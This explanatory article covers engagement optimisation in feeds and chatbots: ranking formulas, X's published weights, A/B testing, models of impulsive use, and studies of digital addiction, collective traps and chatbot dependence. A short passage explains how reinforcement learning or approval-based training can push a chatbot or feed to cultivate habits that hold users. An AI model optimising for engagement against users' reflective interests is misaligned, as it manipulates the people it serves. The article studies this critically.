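# Engagement optimisation by AI systems and the manipulation of what people want

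## How a system is built to hold attention

Companies tune social media feeds, video apps and, increasingly, chatbots to keep people using them. They measure clicks, likes, replies, minutes spent and return visits, which are usually called engagement. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's behaviour to raise those numbers. Critics blame the practice for compulsive use and political anger, and some suspect that it changes what people want. Companies reply that people come back to things they like. Much of the dispute depends on how the systems work, which outsiders have been able to see more clearly since 2023, when Twitter (now X) first published code from its feed.

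Feeds run on recommender systems, software that selects and orders content for each user. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, count the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. Search engines are a less central case because the user types a request, whereas the software behind a feed has to predict what to show without one.

The commercial reason for measuring engagement is simple where advertising pays the bills. A person who stays longer sees more advertisements and leaves more data about what they respond to. A subscription service has less need of the extra minutes, but people who stop using it tend to cancel, so this month's use is a fair guide to next month's renewals. Convenience matters too. Vendrov and Nixon point out that clicks, time spent and daily users are easy to measure and improve, and they argue that such numbers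 track what users care about only weakly. (They also blamed recommenders for addiction and radicalisation, then added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for those harms was weak.)

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X is the best-documented case because no other major social network has opened up elements of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished "For You" feed. When a user opens that feed, the system first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest, from strangers, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48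 hours old.

For each remaining post, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The 2025 model made 15 such predictions per post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

A formula called the value model then combines all these predictions into one score for each post. The system sorts the posts by score, makes some adjustments and shows the top of the list, which is 35 posts in the version the walkthrough describes. The service logs what the user does with them, and engineers train the next version of the prediction model on those logs.

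### The value model

In its common form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

Suppose a feed has three posts to rank and counts only two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
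| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| Friend's news | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| How-to article | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

The angry post comes first, although it is the one this user is least likely to like. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring anger, because the system counts a reply as ten likes and people argue with posts that annoy them. If the reply weight were 1, the friend's news would come first, with a score of 0.21 against 0.11. The two posts change places at a reply weight of 3.

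In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. A platform can change the weights in an afternoon. Li and Gao also stress that any action in the sum can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that few people are likely to answer can still score highly if enough people are likely to tap "like".

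### The weights that X published

For years, outsiders could see the structure of X's ranking formula but little else. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, each with a default of 0.0, because the company set the real values elsewhere. On 13 August 2026, X published working values. Antipov (2026) gives the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"), a Russian trade-press report.

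| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X weights a reply at 5 and a like at 0.5, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the invented example, so it would rank those three posts in the same order.

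Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done, so rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. Readers of the release quickly divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. According to Antipov, the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. For a typical post, then, the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds.

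The system then adjusts the sum. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later posts progressively less, down to a floor of 25%. A further step moves similar posts apart. If two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, which favours a friend's post only to the extent that the model predicts a reply to it.

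The exact weights may matter less than the attention they get suggests. In the 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system, ran it on posts from the 2024 American election, and swapped in the August 2026 values for replies and quotes. The order of the posts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order). This was a simulation on one set of political posts, and it provides little evidence about larger changes, such as dropping replies from the formula.

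Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm whether the published code is the code that runs, and that settings can differ between groups of users in X's own experiments.

### Experiments that pick the winner

Those experiments are A/B tests. A company splits users into groups at random, gives one group the current version and another a changed version, and compares their behaviour. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Suppose an engineer raises the reply weight for 1% of users, and after two weeks that group spends 0.5% more time in the app. The company then ships the change to everyone and tests the next idea.

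Hundreds of repeated tests amount to a search for whatever raises the measured number. Engineers do not need to understand why a variant won. If a redder notification badge and a more quarrelsome feed both increase the minutes users spend, the company keeps both. It may discard a variant that users would have appreciated, because that variant saved them time.

Reading a ranking system's code cannot replace testing how it affects what people see. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. The true figure could be below or above that range, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run such a test.

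Academic researchers use the same random design to study how feeds affect people, and they often report results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ on a scale. If people rate their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of 2 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move them to the 69th, and a full standard deviation to the 84th. An average effect of 0.1 can mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a few people moved a lot and most did not move. A very small effect can still be statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance.

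### The loop between ranking and behaviour

Recommenders are trained on logs of how people responded to a feed that an earlier version of the system had arranged. People click items near the top partly because of their position, and those clicks then count as evidence that the items should be ranked highly.

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, people want to know some fact, such as how well a vaccine works, and their rough views scatter around the truth. They visit a page of news items one person at a time. Before clicking, a visitor can see only which side each item is on, and most visitors prefer items from their own side. An item is also β times as likely to be clicked as an equivalent item one place below it, where β is between 1 and 2. At β = 1.5, the first of ten equivalent items would draw about 38 times as many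 clicks as the last.

After clicking, some visitors "highlight" the item, which stands for a like or a share. They do so only if the item is close to their own view, and visitors with more extreme views are more likely to highlight. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, a click with a highlight adds 1 + η (eta), and the platform puts the most popular item at the top for the next visitor. The platform chooses η, which corresponds to the weights on likes and replies in a real value model.

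In the simulation, clicks cluster around the truth when η is 0. Raising η to 100 splits them into two clusters, one on each side of the truth, because the users keenest to highlight have pushed their favourites up to where everyone else finds them. Engagement rises, but the average distance between the truth and what people read also rises, from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale, and the gap between what the two sides read grows from 1.8 to 2.8.

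The result depends heavily on the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more. Germano and colleagues support this with studies of real sharing, one of which covered more than 10 million American Facebook users and found that shares of political news were concentrated at both ends of the spectrum, with no such pattern for sport or entertainment. The model gives no reason to expect the split on topics where moderates share as eagerly as anyone else. Germano and colleagues also looked at a real increase in η, Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who got their political news online, and from Facebook in particular, moved towards extreme positions after the update relative to people who did not. The groups were not randomly assigned, so their views may have diverged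 for other reasons.

The loop also limits what A/B tests can show. A trial on 1% of users measures how those users respond to a new ranking while everyone else posts as before, so it can't show what happens once the ranking changes for everyone and writers learn what now gets seen.

### The next click and the next few months

The weights in Antipov's list all attach to a viewer's response to the post at hand. None of them rewards the viewer for still using X in the spring. A company that wants to optimise for that can turn to reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward in which a system learns the actions that bring the most reward over time. The quantity to maximise is usually

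r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now (minutes watched today, say), r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 only the next click matters. Close to 1, the sum takes in months of use.

Maximising the time a user spends on an app each day can reduce the total time they spend on it. For example, a video app might choose between sensational clips and better ones. The sensational clips hold a user for 10 minutes a day, but after each daily visit there is a 20% chance that the user quits for good. The better clips hold the same user for 8 minutes a day, with a 10% chance of quitting. A system that maximises viewing time one day at a time picks the sensational clips. Over the user's whole stay, though, they yield an average of 5 visits and 50 minutes, compared with 10 visits and 80 minutes for the better clips.

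A longer horizon can work in the user's favour, because tricks that win attention now but drive people away later count against the system. It also rewards the system for anything it does today that makes the user easier to hold later, whether that is earning their trust or forming a habit. A company can select for the same behaviour without reinforcement learning, though more slowly, by running its A/B tests for three months and keeping whatever brings people back.

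Unlike a feed, which can only rank what other people have made, a chatbot writes the content that users judge. If its developers train it on user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, or on how long conversations last, the training changes what it writes. Outsiders can't read these effects from a short table of coefficients, because they are spread over billions of numbers inside the model.

### What people do and what they say they want

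Everything so far uses behaviour as the guide to what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those people report when asked "stated preferences". The two often differ, which is one reason more use may not mean more benefit.

X's formula relies mostly on revealed preference, but it also counts what users say directly when they tap "not interested". Mick, a user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on that tap had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to 79.

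Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that tried to measure the gap directly. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed each person using a standard list of 19 human values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in the person's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the person chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them. The researchers' explanation, as in the worked example, is that people engage with what angers them and the system counts a reply as a sign that they want more.

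But the survey asked about people's values in life, not what they want in a feed. Someone who prizes harmony may still want to read about a war or argue with a politician they despise. People may also answer questions as the reader they would like to be. Vendrov and Nixon would instead judge recommenders by what users would want if they had more information and more time to think, which a company cannot log directly.

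## When people use more than they want to

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the case for trusting behaviour to a jury in February 2026, in the first lawsuit over social media addiction to reach trial. He argued that Instagram is valuable and that this is why "people will want to use it more", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). He also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, as Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports. Step by step, the argument is:

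1. People choose freely whether to use a service and for how long.
2. They choose what benefits them.
3. So if a change to the service makes people use it more, they benefit more.

This reasoning works well for many products. When a navigation app improves its directions, people open it more often, which is good evidence that the change helped. But people sometimes act on impulse and against their own judgement, and then the second premise is false. They may also use a service only because everyone they know is on it. Their choice is still free in a sense, but it does not show that they are glad the service exists. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion can be false, since people may stay longer only because it takes them longer to get what they came for.

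### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out what happens when the second premise fails. It assumes a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl.

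The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue, weighing what is likely to come next against the time it would take. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how a visit tends to go.

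Four numbers describe the situation:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- **W** is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

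A visit has two stretches. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. The chance of that after any item is 1 − q, so this stretch averages 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. The user would now like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The second stretch therefore averages p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two stretches together gives:

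session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit is below zero, the reflective self never opens the app and the session length is zero.

Now take two video services. On both, a wanted video is worth 4 points and the time it takes is worth 1 point elsewhere.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still wanting more (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
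| Chance of being hooked (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanted videos per visit | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted videos per visit | 1 | 4 |
| Session length | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit | 3 × 5 − 1 = 14 | 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 |

A company that logs only session length cannot tell these services apart, although a visit to A is worth seven times as much as a visit to B. It would see a difference if the videos got worse. Rearranging the formula shows that users quit when v falls below W × [1 + p(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which is 1.2 points for service A and 3 for service B. If the value of a video drops from 4 points to 2, B's users quit while A's keep watching.

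### When more engagement helps and when it hurts

If the company behind service A wants longer sessions, it could look for videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lengthens the average visit from 6 videos to 11 and raises the benefit from 14 to 29, so engagement is an excellent guide to benefit when the company changes q.

It could instead make the videos more moreish and change nothing else:

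| Chance of being hooked (p) | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9375 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Every A/B test up to the fourth row would count as a success. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero benefit. If the company goes slightly past that setting, the user quits "cold turkey", and the company sees no dip in its data beforehand.

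People often enjoy the content that hooks them, so tempting content is not necessarily bad. Suppose v rises with moreishness, from 2 points at p = 0 to 6 points at p = 0.8, with q still at 0.8. The benefit of a visit then rises from 5 to 21 while sessions grow from 5 videos to 9. If v keeps rising at the same rate, the benefit peaks at p = 0.8 and falls to zero at about p = 0.97, where the average visit runs to 34 videos. Compared with the peak, removing everything tempting would reduce users' benefit by 16 points a visit, and maximising session length would reduce it by 21.

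Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nobody is hooked. Suppose someone wants to learn to fix a tap, and each video they watch takes time worth 1 point to them. A single video worth 10 points would teach them, for a net benefit of 9. A series of five videos worth 2 points each would teach the same thing but take five times as long, for a net benefit of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest longer while giving less per item. If nothing on a service is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

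A company can look for signs that people are using its product more than they want to. One is that sessions get longer while fewer people turn up. Another is that many users leave as soon as they get a break reminder, because the break gives the reflective self a chance to decide. If switching on autoplay lengthens gossip sessions far more than science sessions, gossip is probably the harder of the two to stop watching. The effect of menus is harder to judge. Having to choose the next video interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook it. If each has an independent 10% chance, a menu of ten hooks the user about 65% of the time.

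*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models users with consistent preferences and finds that engagement and benefit can differ for them too. A system in this model can deliver close to the highest possible benefit while giving up very little engagement, so the conflict may be easy to reduce, at least for these users. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) keeps the two selves and considers users who try to train the algorithm. In its example, a person wants calm music while working and uses a service that plays one track after another. The service earns more the longer the person listens, and livelier tracks may keep them listening longer. To get calm music, the reflective self has to use the service less whenever it plays the wrong kind, which is hard when the impulsive self controls how long each session lasts.

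### How much use people would rather avoid

Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how much real use is unwanted, and their model leaves out habits that grow with use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both in an experiment that ran from March to July 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022). They use "addiction" in the economist's sense of habit combined with poor self-control, which is looser than the clinical one. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that logged their phone time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start they averaged 153 minutes a day.

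To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Cutting back made it easier to keep using less, and after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

In a test of self-control, a random 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, most people either had to wait a few minutes for more or could get no more that day. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set a limit tight enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

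Allcott and colleagues also calculated how much long-run use comes from poor self-control. They treat temptation as the extra value an hour of scrolling seems to have in the moment, compared with when the person was planning the day. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes. The limits cut it by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, so temptation is worth about 24.3/56 × $2.50, or roughly $1.09 an hour. Habit roughly doubles the effect on use. They estimate that an extra minute a day, kept up indefinitely, builds enough habit to add about half a minute more, which adds another quarter of a minute, and so on. This brings the 24 minutes to about 48, or 31% of all use.

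The 31% figure is less certain than the 16%, because it depends on habits building up as the model assumes. If lower use weakens the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. There are also reasons to think 31% is too low. The calculation assumes that the tool removed all temptation, but participants often overrode it. The limits they chose would have cut their phone use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried also gave a figure above 31%.

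Excess use also varies widely from person to person. A follow-up paper, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The paper puts the harm from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or some $20 billion a year across American users. That is much smaller than most estimates of what people gain, which run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. Like the users of service B, a person can spend far too long on an app and still be better off with it. *Digital addiction* also acknowledges that its data are from 2020, before short videos took over many feeds.

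*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults in all. Researchers told some participants to keep their social media use under 30 or 60 minutes a day. The great majority went over, and the instruction did not improve their mental health. People who ignore a cap may lack self-control, or they may never have wanted to cut back. Allcott's participants, by contrast, chose their own limits, and their phones enforced them. The payments in that study raised well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or depression.

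### Staying because everyone else stays

A person with perfect self-control can still use an app every day and wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023 and found many such people.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to people who had asked for that much or less. Someone who overstated their price could miss a good deal, and someone who understated it could get stuck with a bad one. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers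 said they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since an app is worth less with fewer friends on it.

The last question concerned a joint shutdown, in which all participating students at the university, including the respondent, would deactivate together. Respondents could demand money for this or offer to pay for it. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app they were using. (An earlier draft had $28 and $10, and those figures still circulate.)

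For the average TikTok user, using the app along with everyone else is worth $55 more than being off it alone, but $24 less than everyone being off it. Being off it alone is therefore $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. The $55 figure by itself would suggest that TikTok makes its users much better off. But people join to avoid a loss that exists only because others have joined. Students without an account suffer that loss in full, and 83% of them would pay something to switch TikTok off for everyone. Among users who wished for a shutdown, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying.

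Disbelief in the joint shutdown does not seem to explain the results. Bursztyn and colleagues told students they would carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of students at the university. Respondents in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app. A general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain the results either, because students placed a clearly positive value on navigation apps when asked the same questions. It is less clear how far the findings extend beyond students, whose friends mostly live nearby and use the same few apps. Four weeks is also a short time to go without an app, and people might value a permanent shutdown differently.

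Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather*, describes a later theoretical model of how such a trap forms, by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. A few keen early users, who gain status from being seen, draw in people who dislike the platform but would suffer more by staying out. A company can profit from intensifying the competition for likes and followers, because this enlarges the network even as it makes users worse off. The number of people who quit is therefore a poor measure of whether a platform is harming its users. In Kleinberg's model, users leave once an app stops being worth their time, but people in a trap stay because leaving has become worse too. The two problems may also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one person's overuse draws in friends, who then form habits of their own, but their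 estimates do not include this effect.

### Whether to believe what people do or what they say

*About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time* (Heer, 2026) cites a Pew survey from May and June 2026 in which just over half of American adults said they spend too much time on their phones and only 3% said too little. Defenders of engagement can fairly reply that people tell surveys what sounds respectable. Heer wonders whether people have learned to disapprove of their own phone use. They may also enjoy things they would rather not admit to enjoying, and it is not irrational to watch television that one calls trash.

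The reply is weaker when people give up money to limit their use. In Allcott's experiment, participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the time limits for three more weeks, and 58% gave up something. Someone who only wanted to sound disciplined could have done so for free. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers, who guided them through setting the limits during the surveys. But most kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, and those who set the strictest limits tended to report the most trouble controlling their use.

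The trap experiment allows a more direct comparison, because Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without each app. If people exaggerate their dislike to look good, more of them should reject an app when simply asked than when money is involved. This was true of Instagram, where 57% of users preferred a world without the app and 46% gave it a negative value. The pattern reversed for TikTok, where 33% preferred a world without it and 60% gave it a negative value. The two questions also differ in scope, since one concerns the whole world and the other concerns four weeks on one campus. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole gap between what people say and what they do to wanting to look good.

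Setting a limit and overriding it are both behaviour, and in Allcott's experiment the same people did both. Behaviour therefore can't show what people want until somebody decides which behaviour counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people want what they would choose on reflection. There is a reasonable case for this, because someone who plans an evening in advance can weigh all of it, including the next morning, whereas at eleven o'clock the choice is only about one more video. But plans can also be wrong, because the planner doesn't yet know how good the evening will be and may be a little too strict about pleasure.

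A woman means to put down her novel at midnight and reads until three. A log of her reading looks much like a log of somebody stuck on a video app, and she would have overridden any limit. Under the two-selves model, the last three hours were worthless if her reflective self had had enough by midnight. But it is at least as likely that the book turned out better than she expected and she changed her mind. Allcott and colleagues propose a useful test in their 2026 follow-up. They call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more in future. If she buys the sequel and doesn't want an e-reader that locks at midnight, the late night was probably a good one. She might want the lock before a job interview, so the answer can vary from night to night, even for the same person and book.

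A harder case is the man who regrets his scrolling every evening, deletes the app, and reinstalls it by lunchtime the next day. He may be giving in to impulse. He may need the app because his friends use it to arrange their weekends, or he may enjoy it and delete it out of guilt. His response to two offers would help distinguish these explanations. The first is a free lock on the app that takes a day to undo, and the second is a shutdown that covers his friends as well. If he acts on impulse and knows it, he has reason to accept the lock. If he needs the app because of his friends, he would refuse the lock but might agree to the shutdown. If he refuses both, that suggests he doesn't mean much by his regret, although he may just be overconfident about resisting the app tomorrow. Allcott's participants underestimated their own future use by about 4%, even when reminded of their recent use.

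Even sincere regret would not show that a user should give up the app. On service B, a user regrets an average of four in every six videos but is still right to open the app, because the other two are worth more than the time all six take. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise companies to measure regretted time but not to minimise it, since the surest way to eliminate it is to drive the user away.

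## Addiction and addictive design

Clinicians use the word "addiction" more narrowly than someone who regrets an evening of scrolling might. Heavy use only means a lot of hours, so a translator who works with a chatbot open all day is a heavy user. A habit is something people do on cue without deciding to, like opening Instagram whenever the lift is slow, and it may take up five minutes a day. In behavioural addiction, a person behaves compulsively, loses control over the activity and comes to harm through it. *Digital Addiction* measured habit and weak self-control, so its 31% figure is not an estimate of how many people are addicted.

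### Applying the clinical criteria

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals has an entry for addiction to social media or chatbots. The closest entries concern video games, as *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The American manual, DSM-5, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including preoccupation, withdrawal and lying about how much one plays. A diagnosis requires at least five within 12 months. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 defines gaming disorder by impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and daily life, and continuing despite negative consequences.

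Researchers who study other technologies often borrow the psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of the components of addiction, which includes salience, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. The table applies these four, along with loss of control, to two invented users.

| Criterion | TikTok user, four hours a day | Chatbot user, two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts | Rarely thinks about TikTok between visits | Plans the next scene of a roleplay during lectures |
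| Loss of control: the person cannot limit it | Often watches longer than planned, but cuts back before exams | Sets a limit every Sunday and breaks it by Monday |
| Withdrawal: stopping causes distress | Is bored for a day when there is no signal | Is anxious and irritable whenever the service is down |
| Conflict: it damages the rest of life | Loses some sleep, but keeps up with work and friends | Has stopped seeing friends and is failing two courses |
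| Relapse: attempts to quit fail | Took a month off and now watches less | Has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it within days |

The TikTok user has a strong habit and sometimes poor self-control. The chatbot user meets all five criteria with half as many hours of use. If they swapped apps and nothing else changed, their assessments would stay the same.

Some of the criteria are more informative than others. Anyone who is in love or writing a novel will show salience, and people who use music or running to change how they feel meet Griffiths's criterion of mood modification. Conflict and loss of control better distinguish a disorder from an absorbing interest. Even then, a clinician would want to know what came first, because depression may have led the chatbot user to stop seeing friends before the chatbot filled the time.

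### Whether chatbots are addictive

Many people describe experiences like those of the invented chatbot user. Shen and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and analysed 334 in which people reported their own addictive use of a chatbot. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One person kept deleting an app and downloading it again, and reported chest pain when doing anything else. Griffiths' list also includes tolerance, the need for more of an activity to get the same effect, but the researchers did not tabulate it.

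They sorted most of the entries into three types:

| Type | Entries | What the person does | What seems to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Lives in invented stories, often preferring them to real life | Escape from problems, and the chance to meet favourite characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner | Intimacy and constant agreement |
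| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asks one question after another, at the expense of other tasks | Instant answers |

In all three, users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. The distinction among them may matter for people who want to stop. Roleplayers described substitutes such as writing stories or taking up a hobby as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Making real-life connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it and none of the three roleplayers who did. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but they make sense if the roleplayers mainly miss the stories.

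The study shows that some people have experiences that fit most of the criteria, but not how common such experiences are, because the researchers searched for people who were already complaining of addiction. Nobody interviewed or examined these users, and the three people who coded the entries had backgrounds in computer science. Some users also described earlier problems. Twenty-two of the roleplay entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. A chatbot may have made this worse or replaced another outlet.

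A narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* (2026) covered 12 studies of chatbot use and found that they do not establish addiction. The dispute is mainly about harm. Shen and colleagues were responding to critics who saw too little evidence that chatbots damage people's lives. The 63 entries describing conflict are some evidence that they can, but a post about failing grades does not establish that the chatbot caused them. A small number of people could be in serious trouble without surveys of ordinary users detecting a disorder.

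Another problem with the surveys is that people mean different things by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet they did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants mostly took dependence to mean using a chatbot constantly, for efficiency, and handing tasks over to it. The 74 strongly agreed that chatbots made life easier, but tended to disagree that they used chatbots to manage their feelings. This sounds more like relying on a calculator than like gambling. Some participants worried that their own abilities were fading, which could be a serious harm without being an addiction.

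### How the features are supposed to work

A design can make a product harder to stop using even if few of its users are addicted. Infinite scroll, which loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, is the standard example. In the two-selves model, the interruption at the end of a page gives the reflective self a chance to decide whether to continue, and infinite scroll removes that chance. Conversations with chatbots have no natural end either, and Shen and colleagues argue that this keeps people talking. The mechanism is plausible, but platforms rarely publish trials in which they turn infinite scroll off, so outsiders have little idea how much longer it keeps people scrolling.

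Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, so continuing to watch requires no decision. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off reduced both daily viewing and the length of sessions. This suggests that autoplay does more than save people a click. The study was small, though, and its results may not apply to TikTok, where clips are much shorter than television episodes.

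Notifications give people who have left an app a reason to return. Fitz and colleagues tested changes to them in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), a field experiment with 237 people. Participants whose phones delivered notifications in three batches a day reported better moods and more control over their phones than those who received them as usual. Participants who received none gained few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing out. Notifications evidently interrupt people, but some carry news they want.

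The idea of unpredictable rewards comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals. Animals that received food after a varying number of responses worked hard for it and were slow to give up once the food stopped. Slot machines pay out in a similar way. A feed might show something delightful on one swipe in eight, and the user can't tell which one. Milton and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Flayelle and colleagues that lists such rewards among the features that can weaken control over use.

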